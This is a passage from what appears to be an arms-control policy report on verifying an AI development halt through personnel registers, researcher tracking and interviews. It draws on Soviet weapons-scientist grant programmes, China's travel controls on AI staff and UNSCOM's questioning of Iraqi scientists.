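The larger source of error is the assumption that the independent list is a fair sample. People in a secret laboratory don't publish or attend conferences, so they are missing from the verifier's list for the same reason they are missing from the declaration. If there are 300 of them, the true total is 1,550, but the overlap is still 320 and the formula still gives 1,250. Two truly independent lists of the same lengths would have shared only about 258 names, so the larger overlap makes the estimate too low.

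A host state can exploit this by declaring everyone outsiders could have heard of and leaving out everyone else. All 400 people on the verifier's list would then appear on the declaration, and the formula would give a total of 1,000, implying that nobody was missing. The verifier should therefore keep its list secret until the host state has submitted its declaration, though a careful government could guess most of the names.

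The estimate can also be too high, which makes an honest state's declaration look less complete than it is. If 40 of the 80 unmatched people are on the declaration under a different spelling, the overlap is 360 and the estimated total falls to 1,111. If instead the verifier listed those 40 by mistake and they never did covered work, removing them from its list lowers the total to 1,125. A verifier can use the calculation to identify a declaration that deserves attention, but somebody still has to check each of the 80 names.

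### Whether counting chips would be better

Harack and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach. In an appendix on personnel controls, they consider rules on recruitment and second jobs, limits on travel and contacts, restrictions on electronic devices, and secrecy laws. A host state could give the verifier a lot of information about any of these and still secretly influence its staff, for instance through loyalty tests and threats.

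They also consider having AI systems monitor all key personnel continuously. The host state would still have to prove that no one else could break the agreement, and the monitoring system would be an extraordinarily valuable target for spies. They conclude that fully accounting for everyone who could know a given fact is extremely difficult, while fully accounting for the most advanced AI chips is comparatively easy, so verifiers might do better to focus on the chips.

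Their argument is strong on the problem of proving that nothing has been left undeclared. TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines that only ASML makes, so a verifier can start from the number of chips produced and work out how many are unaccounted for. The verifier has no comparable total for engineers, who can learn the work from a colleague without leaving a record.

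But a personnel register only has to cover the people who do covered work, who are far fewer than the people who could know something about it. Chip counts also have gaps, above all for research that needs only a few chips, and information about people would be most valuable there.

Harack and colleagues' case for starting from declarations partly answers their own objection, because a verifier then only has to find a discrepancy with what the state has declared. Suppose an access log shows that an engineer entered a data centre on 40 nights. Without a register of staff, this means little. With one, if she should be listed and isn't, the host state has made a false declaration, and the verifier can demand an explanation before it knows what she was doing there. A host state that lies about 30 people has to keep the lie consistent with its payrolls, logs and computer records for as long as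 the agreement lasts.

This works only if the hidden team comes into contact with something the verifier can see. A team with its own building, budget and computers might never produce a contradiction, although somebody still has to recruit its members, who still have former colleagues.

Contradictions will also be common in honest registers. If 1% of 5,000 entries are wrong, there are 50 errors, and a government caught hiding somebody will describe the omission as another one. An agreement could allow 30 days to correct an entry, and the verifier could track whether the host state finds its own mistakes or only admits those inspectors have found. Iraq sent its 183 extra names for its chemical programme eight days after the date of the document in which UNMOVIC noted the gap. UNMOVIC had told Britain's UN ambassador on 11 March that Iraq was willing to give more names "in particular areas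 on request", according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. A state that adds names only when asked for specific ones may be telling inspectors little more than they already know.

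## Following and re-employing Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

Russia did not want to tell foreign governments who its weapons scientists were. Sharon Weiner recounts in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that American officials did without a list because insisting on one might have stalled cooperation indefinitely. The United States and its allies instead offered research grants, and applicants had to say who they were, where they worked and what they had worked on before.

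### How many people mattered

The Soviet state had looked after its weapons scientists and restricted their travel. After 1991 the restrictions loosened as the money ran out. By the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996 after his staff had gone more than five months without pay.

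Western officials feared that some Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (Kosminsky, 1992) called for the CIA and the Russian security services to track down and seize any who did.

He also relayed Senate testimony from that January by the CIA's director, Robert Gates, who said that nearly a million people worked on producing Soviet nuclear weapons but only one or two thousand of them could design one. Another estimate was that 3,000 to 5,000 had experience making plutonium or enriching uranium. According to Hansard (1992), a British minister told Parliament in November that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production and that 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information.

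The American and British governments both thought that at most a few thousand people had the most dangerous nuclear knowledge. The group is much larger if it includes people who worked on chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Officials at the science centres, which paid the grants, later estimated that the Soviet Union had 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

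Hardly anyone was tracking Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. The CIA started a list of those whose knowledge was most dangerous, but *The Missing Link* (Zinberg 1995) found that the United States and the former Soviet states had agreed to monitor only several hundred nuclear scientists. Even if all of them were designers, hundreds of other designers went unmonitored.

Emigration statistics did not help either. One Russian ministry estimated that 90,000 scientists left the country in 1991, about 95% of them for Israel, Germany or the United States. Zinberg pointed out that if five scientists go to work for Iran or Libya, it matters little whether 100 or 100,000 emigrated in total.

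### From proposal to bank account

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar centre in Kiev. The Moscow centre began funding projects in 1994 and the Kiev centre in 1995. A 2001 GAO report describes how they worked.

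The centres wanted senior scientists who had developed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. A team could include junior scientists and technicians, but American reviewers recommended rejecting projects in which fewer than half the scientists were former senior weapons scientists. The funders could not independently check a scientist's weapons experience, so they relied on the scientist's own government to certify it.

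A team wrote a proposal, which its institute sent to the national government for approval. The centre then checked that the proposal contained a work plan and passed it to the funders, who each decided separately whether to fund it. US officials looked for conflicts with foreign policy, such as an institute's links with Iran, and asked outside scientists to judge the quality of the research. They also checked whether the research could help somebody build weapons, and rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31.

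After the centre's governing board approved a project, staff wrote an agreement with a detailed work plan and budget. The centre paid participants directly into their personal bank accounts, and the institute received no more than 10% of the project's cost for overheads. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

In return, the scientists let foreigners see what they were doing. They filled in timesheets, and the institute sent the centre financial and technical reports every quarter. The centre checked the accounts before it paid anyone. At least once during each project, its specialists spent a day at the institute, where they interviewed scientists confidentially, compared timesheets with the accounts and looked at experimental results. The centre's staff also heard from project scientists about once a week,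 often about equipment or conference travel. Foreign collaborators visited too, and American auditors made 84 further checks in 1999 and 2000.

The centres had no power to compel weapons scientists, but they persuaded thousands of them to give their names, record their working days and answer questions in private. All of this would be useful to a verifier. The worst violation that officials at the Kiev centre could recall was a scientist who charged for time he had spent in hospital.

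The visits were a weak test of honesty, though, because institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice and most of the centres' monitoring staff were Russians and Ukrainians, hired jointly by the funders and the host government. The State Department said it was confident in these staff. Many were former weapons scientists, which probably made them harder to deceive about the science.

### The rest of the working year

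The centres could monitor scientists' work only on the days they paid for. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, but three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer on them, and only 3% worked on them full time. GAO's breakdown implies an average of roughly 70 days, or about a third of a 220-day working year.

That makes about 460,000 days of observed work. If all 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had still been working, they would have worked between 6.6 million and 16.5 million days that year, so the American projects covered 3% to 7% of their time. The true share was higher, because many scientists had retired, died or changed careers, and other funders also paid for projects. But even three times that share would have left most of their time unobserved, with ample time for a secret project.

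The auditors had no right to ask about the remaining days. The agreements did not forbid scientists to continue weapons research for their institutes, including research on Russia's own nuclear weapons. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal to the Moscow centre, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists.

### Evidence that the grants worked

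The Moscow centre spent over $860 million on about 2,760 projects, with about 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. That is less than $12,000 per participant, including equipment, and many of the participants were junior scientists and technicians. By early 2001 the two centres together had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, or between 28% and 70% of the estimated total.

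*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credited the Moscow centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. Testing this claim requires knowing how many would have left without the grants.

The best evidence on this comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They questioned just over 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber, in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, reported that 21% would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Among scientists with a Western grant the figure was 12%, compared with 25% among those without one. (Since the two groups were the same size, these figures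 should average out at 21%, but they come to about 18.5%, so at least one of the three is probably imprecise.)

A gap of 13 percentage points in a sample this large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the grants changed anybody's mind. Western funders may have chosen better scientists, who had less reason to leave. Some evidence against this is that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. It is harder to rule out that people who liked the West were both more likely to apply for its money and less likely to want to work in Iran. The State Department's ISTC programme also paid for the survey, so a scientist hoping for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

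More seriously, the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the places where most of Gates's one or two thousand designers probably worked. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which is mildly reassuring about the people the survey could not reach.

### Paying the wrong people

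The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme for former weapons scientists, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) called for a reassessment of it. GAO's auditors had examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 people and found that more than half of the people did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Those who claimed none received about $10 million, or 40% of the projects' pay, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. Some institutes told the auditors that the money had helped them attract and keep younger scientists. The department accepted that it needed better records of people's weapons experience but disputed the overall conclusion, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008).

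Weiner thinks the problem went well beyond this programme. She estimates that at least half the resources of the American redirection programmes went to people with no relevant weapons skills. Some programmes asked applicants to tick their skills on a short checklist and rarely verified the answers. Others counted anyone old enough to have worked at a weapons institute in Soviet times, and one treated everyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential weapons scientist. Institute managers had a reason to overstate the number of weapons experts on a project, because projects with more of them were more likely to be approved.

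Not all of this money was wasted, since skilled technicians, retired staff and key administrators can also give away sensitive information, as Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the research organisation RAND, argue. But errors in the grant records matter more if a verifier wants to use the records as a list of experts. An AI register compiled this way would include many people who had called themselves frontier researchers to get funding.

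### Danilenko and the missing recruits

Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by the end of the 1990s, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. The State Department later mentioned continuing anecdotal reports that officials from states seeking weapons had approached scientists, especially in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

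The best-known suspected recruit is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked for three decades, until 1989, at a leading Soviet institute for nuclear weapons design. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had given Iran important technical help, and other sources identified him as Danilenko. He denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had no connection with nuclear weapons. He specialised in using explosives to make tiny diamonds, which have civilian uses, but some of the same skills help in designing the explosive charges that compress a bomb's core. A record of his employers and journeys could therefore show that he was worth questioning, but not what he had taught anyone.

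Weiner notes that the American redirection programmes supported only people who still worked at their institutes. They would have missed Danilenko, who had left before the programmes existed. Their organisers also assumed that a scientist who sold his skills would move abroad, so they gave too little attention to the internet and to what scientists said at conferences in places like Iran.

The small number of known cases could mean that the grants worked, that other cases remain hidden, or that there was little demand for the scientists. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes almost never gave important work to foreigners, which suggests that many Russians willing to go would not have received an offer.

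### Russia leaves

Some Russian officials distrusted foreign grants from the start. In January 1995 a leaked counterintelligence document accused Americans of using a separate fund for Russian scientists, set up by the financier George Soros, to steal discoveries. The science minister denounced the document, but parliament still held hearings on it, as Zinberg describes.

President Dmitry Medvedev announced on 11 August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. By April 2011, officials were negotiating the closure of its Moscow headquarters, The Moscow Times (2011) reported. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, and its members renewed the agreement in 2015 with a worldwide mission, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. Foreign governments had observed Russian scientists through the visits and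 timesheets that came with ISTC projects, and they lost this view when Russia no longer wanted the funding.

### Whether AI researchers would accept the bargain

Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a precedent for their draft treaty, but supporting AI researchers would cost far more per person. A Russian scientist who worked on ISTC projects for a full year earned less than $5,000. Assuming it took $500,000 a year to replace an AI researcher's income, which is probably too low for the best-paid, supporting 5,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is almost three times what the Moscow centre spent on projects in well over a decade. Governments worried enough to halt AI development could afford this, though they might find it hard to justify to voters.

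A halt to AI development would also reduce what AI researchers could earn, but most could still find well-paid work in ordinary software or finance. This makes them less likely than an impoverished physicist to sell their skills abroad, though it also means a verifier has less to offer them in return for cooperating. Russian scientists filled in timesheets for five times the average wage, but a researcher who already has several million dollars might not do the same.

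Such a person might value permission to do research more than cash. The draft treaty bans the largest training runs and allows medium-sized ones only with approval and monitoring. The coalition could require anyone who wants to work on an approved run to report all their other work. This would fill the largest gap in the ISTC's records, at least for people who apply and answer honestly.

Redirection would not help much against a government that is itself breaking the agreement. The science centres dealt with scientists who might act against their own government's wishes, and that government helped to run the scheme. A state with a secret AI project would not let its staff apply, just as the four Russian military institutes never did. Redirection is better suited to preventing researchers who are put out of work in the United States or China from taking their skills to a country outside the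 agreement.

American reviewers worried that grants could sustain weapons institutes that would otherwise have cut back their research. Similarly, civilian AI projects would keep researchers practicing skills that might otherwise fade during a halt. Paying them for unrelated work would avoid this, but fewer would probably agree to it.

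## Following where AI researchers work and travel

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, wrote to Stalin urging him to look into an atomic bomb. Flerov had read recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany and found nothing in them about nuclear fission, a subject he had worked on before the war. He concluded that physicists in those countries were working on it in secret. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais 1990) cites a veteran of the Soviet bomb project who thought the letter may have played some role in Stalin's decision to start it later that year.

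Flerov was right about all three countries, but he could not tell from the silence how far each had got. Germany's effort had little official backing and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some physicists had also wanted silence because they foresaw what nuclear weapons could do. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a group of them who tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions.

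The inference worked because physicists had recently been publishing on fission, so the lack of new papers stood out. Silence from AI researchers is less informative because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. An agreement that banned frontier research would make silence even less informative, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the banned topics, just as researchers in a hidden laboratory would. A verifier would have to follow individual researchers to find out what they were doing instead.

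### Finding scientists through letters and a phone book

After the Second World War, American and British intelligence tried to track a few leading German scientists and well over a hundred technicians whom the Soviet Union had recruited for its nuclear programme. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt's declassified CIA history, explains how analysts looked for them. Many of the scientists were well known, so the analysts could judge their specialities, but not what each group was working on or where.

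The scientists' letters home were the best source. Soviet censors cut them heavily, and from 1947 every letter gave the same Moscow post box as its return address. But the writers still mentioned the weather. British analysts compared the weather described by one group of radiation biologists with weather charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals fitted. One member of the group had also described his train journey in enough detail for the analysts to match it with the timetable. The journey led to the area around Kyshtym, where a reactor had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

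The analysts worked out who lived near whom from events that several people mentioned, such as an outbreak of scarlet fever. American researchers rearranged Moscow's 1951 telephone book by number and street address to identify a laboratory in the city. Several hundred people, including Flerov, shared the laboratory's three numbers.

This work was slow. The British did not locate the Kyshtym group until 1951, two years after a Soviet nuclear test that came sooner than the CIA expected. A secret AI project, by comparison, might finish a training run in months.

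Some of the scientists in the secret programme also kept publishing, so a search only for scientists who had stopped would have missed them. Dmitriy Petrov, a Moscow professor, supervised research on porous metal membranes for enriching uranium. In 1947 and 1948 he published papers on catalysts made by the same method, with pores of about the right size for the membranes. A defector who had worked for him described the method to Western intelligence.

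### What a researcher's records can show

AI researchers today leave more traces than German physicists did in 1947. The most useful traces come from several sources, and each can change for reasons unrelated to a secret project.

| Trace | What it can show | Who can usually get it | Innocent reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax records | Employer and dates of employment | Home state | Redundancy, parental leave, a new job |
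| Papers and lists of model contributors | Topics and collaborators | Anyone | The employer stops publishing |
| Conference attendance | Presence at a place on a date | Organisers, and anyone in the case of speakers | No travel budget, or no visa |
| Professional profiles | The job a person claims to have | Usually anyone | Neglect, or a wish for privacy |
| Visa applications | Employer and purpose of a trip | The country visited | Fewer trips abroad |
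| Border and flight records | Dates and destinations | Home state and the country visited | Family, holidays, illness |

Papers appear months after the work they describe, so a researcher could join a secret project in January and still have new papers coming out in the summer. Online profiles are more current but easy to fake, since a person can keep an old job listed for years.

Visa and border records are most useful for detecting people who take their skills to another country. A government running a secret project at home can move a researcher from Hangzhou to a site in western China, and no foreign state will have a record of the journey. American visa files also probably cover fewer foreign researchers than they used to. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (2026) reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89%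 since 2017.

### Who does the monitoring

A researcher's home state has the best records of where they work and travel, and it can order employers to supply more. It can use these records to stop researchers from selling their skills abroad, as the Soviet state did with its weapons scientists. But other states can't rely on the records to detect a secret project run by the home state, because the home state would be the employer.

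A foreign intelligence service can combine public profiles with intercepted messages and stolen databases, but it faces the disclosure dilemma if it wants to use its findings publicly. A treaty body can openly ask a government where a researcher has gone, and can count a refusal to answer against that government. But it depends mostly on information that governments choose or are obliged to hand over.

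Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body would mainly collect and combine information. The agreement encourages governments to gather intelligence but does not require them to, because Scher and colleagues reason that fear of superintelligence already gives them enough motive. The treaty body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so if it kept a record of Chinese researchers' movements, American intelligence would get a copy.

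### Employment status, with and without whereabouts

The published drafts differ on whether to monitor researchers' whereabouts. Article IX of the treaty text that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) proposes monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. An earlier version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same phrase, but the current version has only "employment status".

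The current version does not explain this deletion, which makes the Moscow science centre a closer precedent. Both versions cite the centre, which recorded what weapons scientists did on the days it paid for but not where they were the rest of the time. The deletion may also be part of a general softening of the text. As a template for severe penalties, the earlier version offered a 1946 American law that allowed the death penalty for passing on nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. The current version mentions only the law's fines and imprisonment, and warns that the precedent may not apply directly.

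Concern about giving researchers' locations to a rival could be another reason. In the book's treaty, an international agency would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while Scher and colleagues give these jobs to the United States and China. But their earlier version, which still included whereabouts, also gave the two countries these jobs, so this concern can't be the whole explanation.

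A university might employ a researcher who spends four days a week at a military data centre. A verifier that checked only employment would miss this. One that followed her movements would notice within weeks, but it would also learn where she sleeps, which doctor she sees and when she is away from home. It would learn the same about thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

As a middle option, an agreement could ask each declared researcher's employer to report any absence of more than 30 days from the declared place of work, with the reason and the expected date of return. That would reveal the university researcher's second job only if the university reported honestly, or if the verifier compared its reports with building access logs. But it would give the verifier a specific claim to check without recording everyone's movements.

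### China's controls on AI staff

China has restricted the travel of some AI staff since about 2025. The evidence for the earlier restrictions comes from press reports that cite unnamed people, while the later ones appear in published regulations.

The first reported case was at the AI company DeepSeek. According to The Next Web, staff began handing in their passports in March, shortly after the release of the company's R1 model. This was presumably March 2025, since R1 came out that January, but the article, published in May 2026, also places it "earlier this year". The Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared leaks, the loss of valuable technology to American companies, and the detention of Chinese executives as bargaining chips.

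In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI start-up Manus, from Singapore to Beijing. After Meta's $2 billion purchase of their company, the agency questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

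On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had widened its travel controls. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) summarises the report, saying that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed "approval from relevant authorities" before going abroad. It was unclear whether this depended on seniority or role. The Next Web adds that employers were asking top researchers for their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. China had long held the passports of some academics and managers of state companies, but applying this to private AI firms was new.

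Two published regulations followed. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they restrict sending technical staff to work abroad and giving technical guidance or training across borders when either relates to prohibited exports. On 31 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued provisions on leaving and entering the country, effective 15 September.

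*China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) explains that these provisions allow government departments to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed limit, unlike the other exit bans in the provisions, which last between six months and three years. The authorities must normally give the person written reasons, but can withhold them for the sake of national security or a criminal investigation. On these accounts, neither regulation requires every AI researcher to ask permission to travel, and the evidence for such a requirement is still Bloomberg's report.

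These controls keep skilled people and their knowledge inside China. Under an agreement, exit controls could stop experts from taking banned work to a country that had not signed. But the controls don't show whether researchers are refraining from dangerous work at home, so outsiders would need another way to check.

The controls show that a government can keep track of such people. Officials must have a list of names, or a rule for producing one, to decide who needs permission, and somebody has to hold the passports. The Next Web estimates that several thousand researchers could come under the controls, and Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about that many top technical staff worldwide. The controls are therefore some evidence against Harack and colleagues' view that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. But their main objection remains, because a government could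 keep a full list for itself and give a verifier a shorter one.

Exit controls may also make a foreign monitor's job harder. Chinese researchers who stop going to conferences abroad no longer appear on attendance lists, and their foreign colleagues have fewer chances to ask what they are working on. If hundreds of people stop travelling because of a new rule, a monitor will find it harder to notice the few who have stopped for another reason.

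### When a researcher goes quiet

Suppose a verifier follows 5,000 researchers and raises an alarm whenever one of them goes quiet, meaning that the person stops publishing, attending conferences and updating a profile. Each year 250 go quiet for ordinary reasons such as illness, parenthood or a job in finance. Another 50 join a secret project. Even if the verifier notices every case, the share of alarms that are real is

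50 ÷ (50 + 250) = 1 in 6.

This calculation assumes that the secret project exists. If the verifier thinks the chance of that is only 10%, it should expect an average of 5 real alarms a year alongside the 250 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real then falls to about 1 in 51.

A rise in the total number of alarms would be hard to interpret, because the ordinary rate is unlikely to stay at exactly 5% from year to year. If it did, and people went quiet independently of one another, chance would usually move the total of 250 by only 15 or so, so 300 would be suspicious. But if the rate rose to 6% because two companies stopped publishing, there would also be 300 alarms, all of them false. China's travel controls could have a similar effect on a verifier that relied heavily on conference attendance. If the controls made another 100 innocent people look quiet, only 1 alarm in 8 would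 be real.

The odds improve when several people go quiet in similar circumstances. Suppose the secret project exists and recruits all 50 people within two months, while the 250 innocent cases are spread evenly over the year. About 42 of them fall in the same two months. Suppose also that the 5,000 researchers work at 50 laboratories of equal size, and that the recruits come from only five of them. Of the 50 recruits, 40 move to the same region, but only 5% of the others do.

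| Who raises an alarm | Recruits | Others | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who goes quiet during the year | 50 | 250 | 1 in 6 |
| Those who go quiet in the same two months | 50 | about 42 | Just over half |
| Same two months, same five laboratories | 50 | about 4 | About 9 in 10 |
| Same two months, same region | 40 | about 2 | About 19 in 20 |

A real verifier should expect worse results than these figures, which are based on innocent people leaving one at a time. Colleagues often leave together to found a company, and a single round of redundancies can produce dozens of alarms at one laboratory. A new company usually looks for customers or investors within a year or so, which helps to explain why the group left, but that is a long time for a verifier to wait.

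The verifier also wouldn't know in advance which two months, laboratories or region to look at. If it searches enough combinations, some will look suspicious by chance. So it should decide beforehand what counts as a cluster, for example five people from one laboratory within 60 days, and test that rule on several years of records from before the agreement.

A careful government could avoid creating clusters. If it recruited ten people a year from ten different laboratories, only 1 alarm in 26 would be real, and looking for shared timing or employers would hardly help to identify the real ones. But the government would need five years to assemble a team of 50. It could also have some of the recruits keep publishing, as Petrov did, but writing papers for show would leave them less time for the secret work.

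The harm from false alarms depends on how the verifier responds to them. It is smaller if they lead only to interviews. A person picked at random from the 5,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance of being a recruit, and even the simplest alarm makes the search about 17 times more efficient than picking at random. At four inspector-days each, 300 interviews would keep between five and six inspectors busy for a year. False alarms matter more if they lead to accusations or surprise inspections. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so the verifier would have to save them for strong clusters.

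Most alarms would not need an interview. The verifier could ask the host state where the person now works and check the answer with the new employer. But a government running a secret site could invent a job for a missing researcher, or bring her back for a day to meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then have to question her to judge her account of the past year.

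## Interviews under compulsion in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

From 1991 to 1998, UNSCOM and the IAEA questioned Iraqi weapons scientists who could rarely refuse to attend and had good reason to fear their government if they said too much. Iraq had lost the Gulf War, and the Security Council kept it under economic sanctions until it disarmed. Inspectors learned a great deal from these interviews, but mostly after a document or sales record had made Iraq's official story impossible to maintain.

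### What Iraq had to provide

UN Security Council Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and let inspectors verify what it declared. The Arms Control Association notes that this put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its compliance. The Council passed the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it could also authorise military force. Resolution 707, in August, demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" and immediate access to records. Resolution 715, in October, approved a long-term monitoring plan that let inspectors question staff at the sites they visited.

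Iraq still kept people from being interviewed. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, an American intelligence assessment, lists further resolutions the Council passed from 1996 demanding access to Iraqi officials for interviews. Inspectors could use these powers to get a scientist into an interview, but not to make him tell the truth. They did not get an explicit right to interview people in private or abroad until 2002.

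### How the questioning worked

Inspectors found people to interview through captured documents, earlier visits and the records of foreign firms that had sold Iraq equipment. They questioned some people individually and others in groups, asking when their programme began, who approved it, which sites took part and how much it produced. They then compared the accounts with one another, with Iraq's imports and with the physical evidence they could find.

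UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes several problems with these interviews. UNSCOM sometimes announced interviews in advance so that the right people would be there, but this also gave Iraq time to prepare them. Many inspectors asked vague questions, hoping a revealing answer would give them a lead, but they seldom got one. Some recordings were unintelligible. When interviewers compared notes afterwards, they found they had understood the same answers very differently.

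Translation made this worse. Many interpreters came from other Arab countries and did not know Iraqi usage, and few could follow both missile guidance and microbiology. Some inspectors still treated a translated answer like court testimony, to be examined word by word and used later against the speaker or his colleagues. A scientist could appear to contradict himself because two interpreters had chosen different words. Many of the Iraqis spoke good English, but UNMOVIC thought interviewees should always have the right to use their own language, so that they would be less likely to misspeak.

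### Jafar and the seized documents

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, led Iraq's effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq did not declare it at first. In late June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed trucks driving away with equipment for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on several methods of enrichment. But Jafar and his colleagues insisted that the work was peaceful and that Iraq had no weapons programme.

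In September an IAEA team led by the American inspector David Kay searched buildings in Baghdad and found thousands of pages of the programme's records. One progress report described work on a nuclear weapon at a site called Al Atheer. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, and held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to hand over others. The papers included personnel records, which the Iraqis were especially unwilling to lose. In October Iraq admitted that it had done research on building a weapon.

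This admission revealed little beyond what was in the documents. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to build a bomb with highly enriched uranium taken from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. It hid this from inspectors until August 1995. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, describes a nuclear programme that employed thousands of scientists. Probably only a few of them knew of the crash programme, but they kept it secret through four years of questioning. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Baker and colleagues' premise that large groups leak.

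### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

The biological programme was harder to find because its equipment had many ordinary uses. In the autumn of 1991 inspectors visited ten sites, including a blood bank and a pharmaceutical plant, but found no biological weapons, according to CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016). Until 1995 Iraq maintained that it had only had a small defensive research project, which employed ten people and ran from 1985 to 1990.

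Iraq's false account was close to the truth in places. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) contains UNSCOM's account of the history that Iraq gave later. According to that history, the biological weapons group did have ten people at the end of 1985. It grew to about 18 after moving to another site in 1987, and in 1988 a workforce of eight made botulinum toxin at a converted plant. An interviewee could describe the early years accurately and leave out what happened next.

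In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the biological programme, comparing what Iraq had imported with what it still held or had legitimately used. The most revealing item was growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Foreign suppliers kept their own sales records, which Iraq could not alter. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reports that about 17 tonnes of the medium were unexplained.

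Iraq said it had bought the growth medium for medical use. But hospitals use small packs, because the powder spoils once opened, and Iraq's had arrived in large drums. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* records that the quantities far exceeded medical needs and that the documents Iraq gave as support were forgeries.

After the review, inspectors had specific questions to ask, and they interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Rihab Taha, a British-trained microbiologist who had led the biological weapons group, and her colleagues had to account for tonnes of growth medium that their supposed ten-person project could not have used. They kept denying that they had made weapons, but their explanations did not fit the sales records. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM became convinced that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

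On 1 July 1995 Iraqi officials admitted to Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had made large quantities of two agents at a factory called Al Hakam. They still denied filling any weapons with them. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, did not leave the country until 7 August, so his defection cannot explain this admission.

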